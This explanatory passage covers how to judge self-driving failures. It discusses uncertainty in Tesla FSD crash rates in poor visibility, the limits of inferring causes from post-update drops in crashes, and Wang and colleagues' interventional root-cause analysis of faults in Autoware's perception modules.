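Suppose FSD has 0.3 crashes per million miles in clear conditions. If the nine crashes happened over 10 million miles of poor visibility, the rate there is 0.9, three times as high. If they happened over 100 million miles, it is 0.09, less than a third of the rate in clear conditions. Even if the distance were known exactly, nine crashes are so few that the 95% confidence interval would run from about half the estimated rate to about twice.

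NHTSA has asked Tesla how many miles its vehicles have driven in each month since July 2024, broken down by model and by driving mode, such as FSD or manual driving, but not by visibility. An analyst could estimate some of the mileage in poor visibility by matching trips with weather records, or by using a car's position, direction and the time to work out when it was facing a low sun. Neither method would show when dust from the vehicle ahead had reduced visibility.

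The count of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency also counts only crashes in which FSD was engaged at some point between 15 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. If many drivers switch FSD off as soon as they see fog, the counted crashes come from drivers who trusted it for longer.

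Even a correct comparison of rates could be confounded, for example because the sun is low during many commutes, when traffic is dense.

### When failures stop after an update

Companies usually change their software after a crash, but the change does not by itself show what caused the crash. Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected 3 of the 9 incidents" if it had been installed. This claim is cautious, because an earlier alert would have affected an incident even if the driver had then reacted too late to prevent the crash.

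If crashes in poor visibility stopped after this update, that could be due to chance. Suppose there were three crashes in the year before and none in the year after. If the risk had stayed the same, three crashes over the two years would all fall in the first year one time in eight.

A fall in crashes could come from any of several changes Tesla made, or from drivers who had read about the investigation and become more careful. In 2024, the company changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Release notes from December 2024 mention better camera cleaning, and in April 2025 Tesla announced a way of processing camera signals, called direct photon counting, that it said eliminates the problem with glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when the degradation update had reached vehicles, or which ones had it.

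A staggered release would give better evidence. If Tesla sent an update to half of its cars, chosen at random, it could compare the two halves over the same weeks, in the same weather. This would measure the effect of the whole update. To isolate the effect of one of two changes in the update, Tesla would need four groups: one with neither change, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both.

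A replay can make the same comparison for a single crash. Uber had changed its software extensively, so its replay shows only that the revised software as a whole would have braked for Herzberg. Replaying the recording with only the new rule for keeping old positions, then with only the new classifier, would have shown whether either change was enough.

A remedy can also succeed without removing the original cause. Adding radar might prevent crashes in glare, but it could equally prevent crashes that happen because the camera network has learned too little about lorries.

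### Replacing the output of a module

In *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (2025), Wang, Zhou and colleagues automate the search for the faulty part of Autoware, an open-source driving system. Its perception software has separate modules that detect objects in camera images or lidar points, merge the results, and track the objects over time. An error in an early module can spread through all the later ones, so the log may contain many wrong outputs from one origin.

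The causal model has two layers. The upper layer is a graph of the modules, with arrows following the flow of data. In the lower layer, each module has four possible faults: it misses an object, reports one that does not exist, misclassifies an object, or gets its position, speed or shape wrong by more than a set threshold. The software records each fault as 0 or 1 and combines the four digits into one binary number. For example, a module that gets an object's class and position wrong has the code 0011, or 3 in decimal.

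The graph shows which modules could have caused the failure. To find out which ones did, the method intervenes:

1. It runs the scenario and records the output of every module.
2. It compares the outputs with the true objects and marks the modules with faults as suspects.
3. It replaces a suspect's output with the correct one, which Wang and colleagues call the intervention oracle, and runs the rest of the system on it.
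4. If the failure disappears, the suspect remains a candidate. The method uses the results to rule out whole branches of the graph and then single modules, and repeats the process with other modules and combinations.
5. For the modules that remain, it decodes the numbers to see which kinds of fault occurred.

Suppose the camera detector misses a pedestrian, so the merging module and the tracker leave her out too. Correcting the detector's output can help locate the fault. If the merging module and the tracker then work normally, their errors came from the detector. If the tracker still loses her, it has a fault of its own. Correcting the tracker's output instead would reveal little about the cause, because it would remove the failure wherever the fault was.

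The method reached an average F1 score of 95.39% on real faults that Autoware users had documented on GitHub. This score combines the share of reported causes that are correct with the share of true causes that the method finds. The method found 89.83% of the true causes on average when the researchers injected faults into various modules. Wang and colleagues also tried it on a real vehicle and on Apollo, another driving system. They contrast it with adaptive interventional debugging, an earlier method that also intervenes but assumes that each failure has a single root cause.

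Their own method allows several causes, but only if each could produce the failure alone. They exclude failures that require two faults together, because they found none among the faults reported for Autoware. This exclusion may be reasonable for programming errors but is harder to accept for weather, because a system that combines two sensors may fail only when both do, as in the example of Gansch and colleagues. If fog impairs both the camera and the lidar, correcting either module might restore the detection, and the method has no established way to handle this.

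The oracle also requires the true positions and classes of the objects. A simulator supplies this information, and Wang and colleagues used recorded event logs for physical vehicles. After a crash, investigators may have to reconstruct it from video. That is still easier than editing the fog out of a photograph, because they need to know only where the pedestrian was, not how she would have looked in clear air. The system must also have separate modules with readable outputs. A network that plans a path directly from camera images, like the one in *Lost in Fog*, has few places to insert a correct output.

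For the woman on the November road, the method would probably identify the camera detector as the faulty component and a missed object as the fault. This would rule out the tracker and the braking software, and the company would know which team should work on the problem. The result would be the same whether the fog, the dusk, the dark coat or the parked van had lowered her score, because the oracle replaces the detector's output and does not change the scene in front of the camera.
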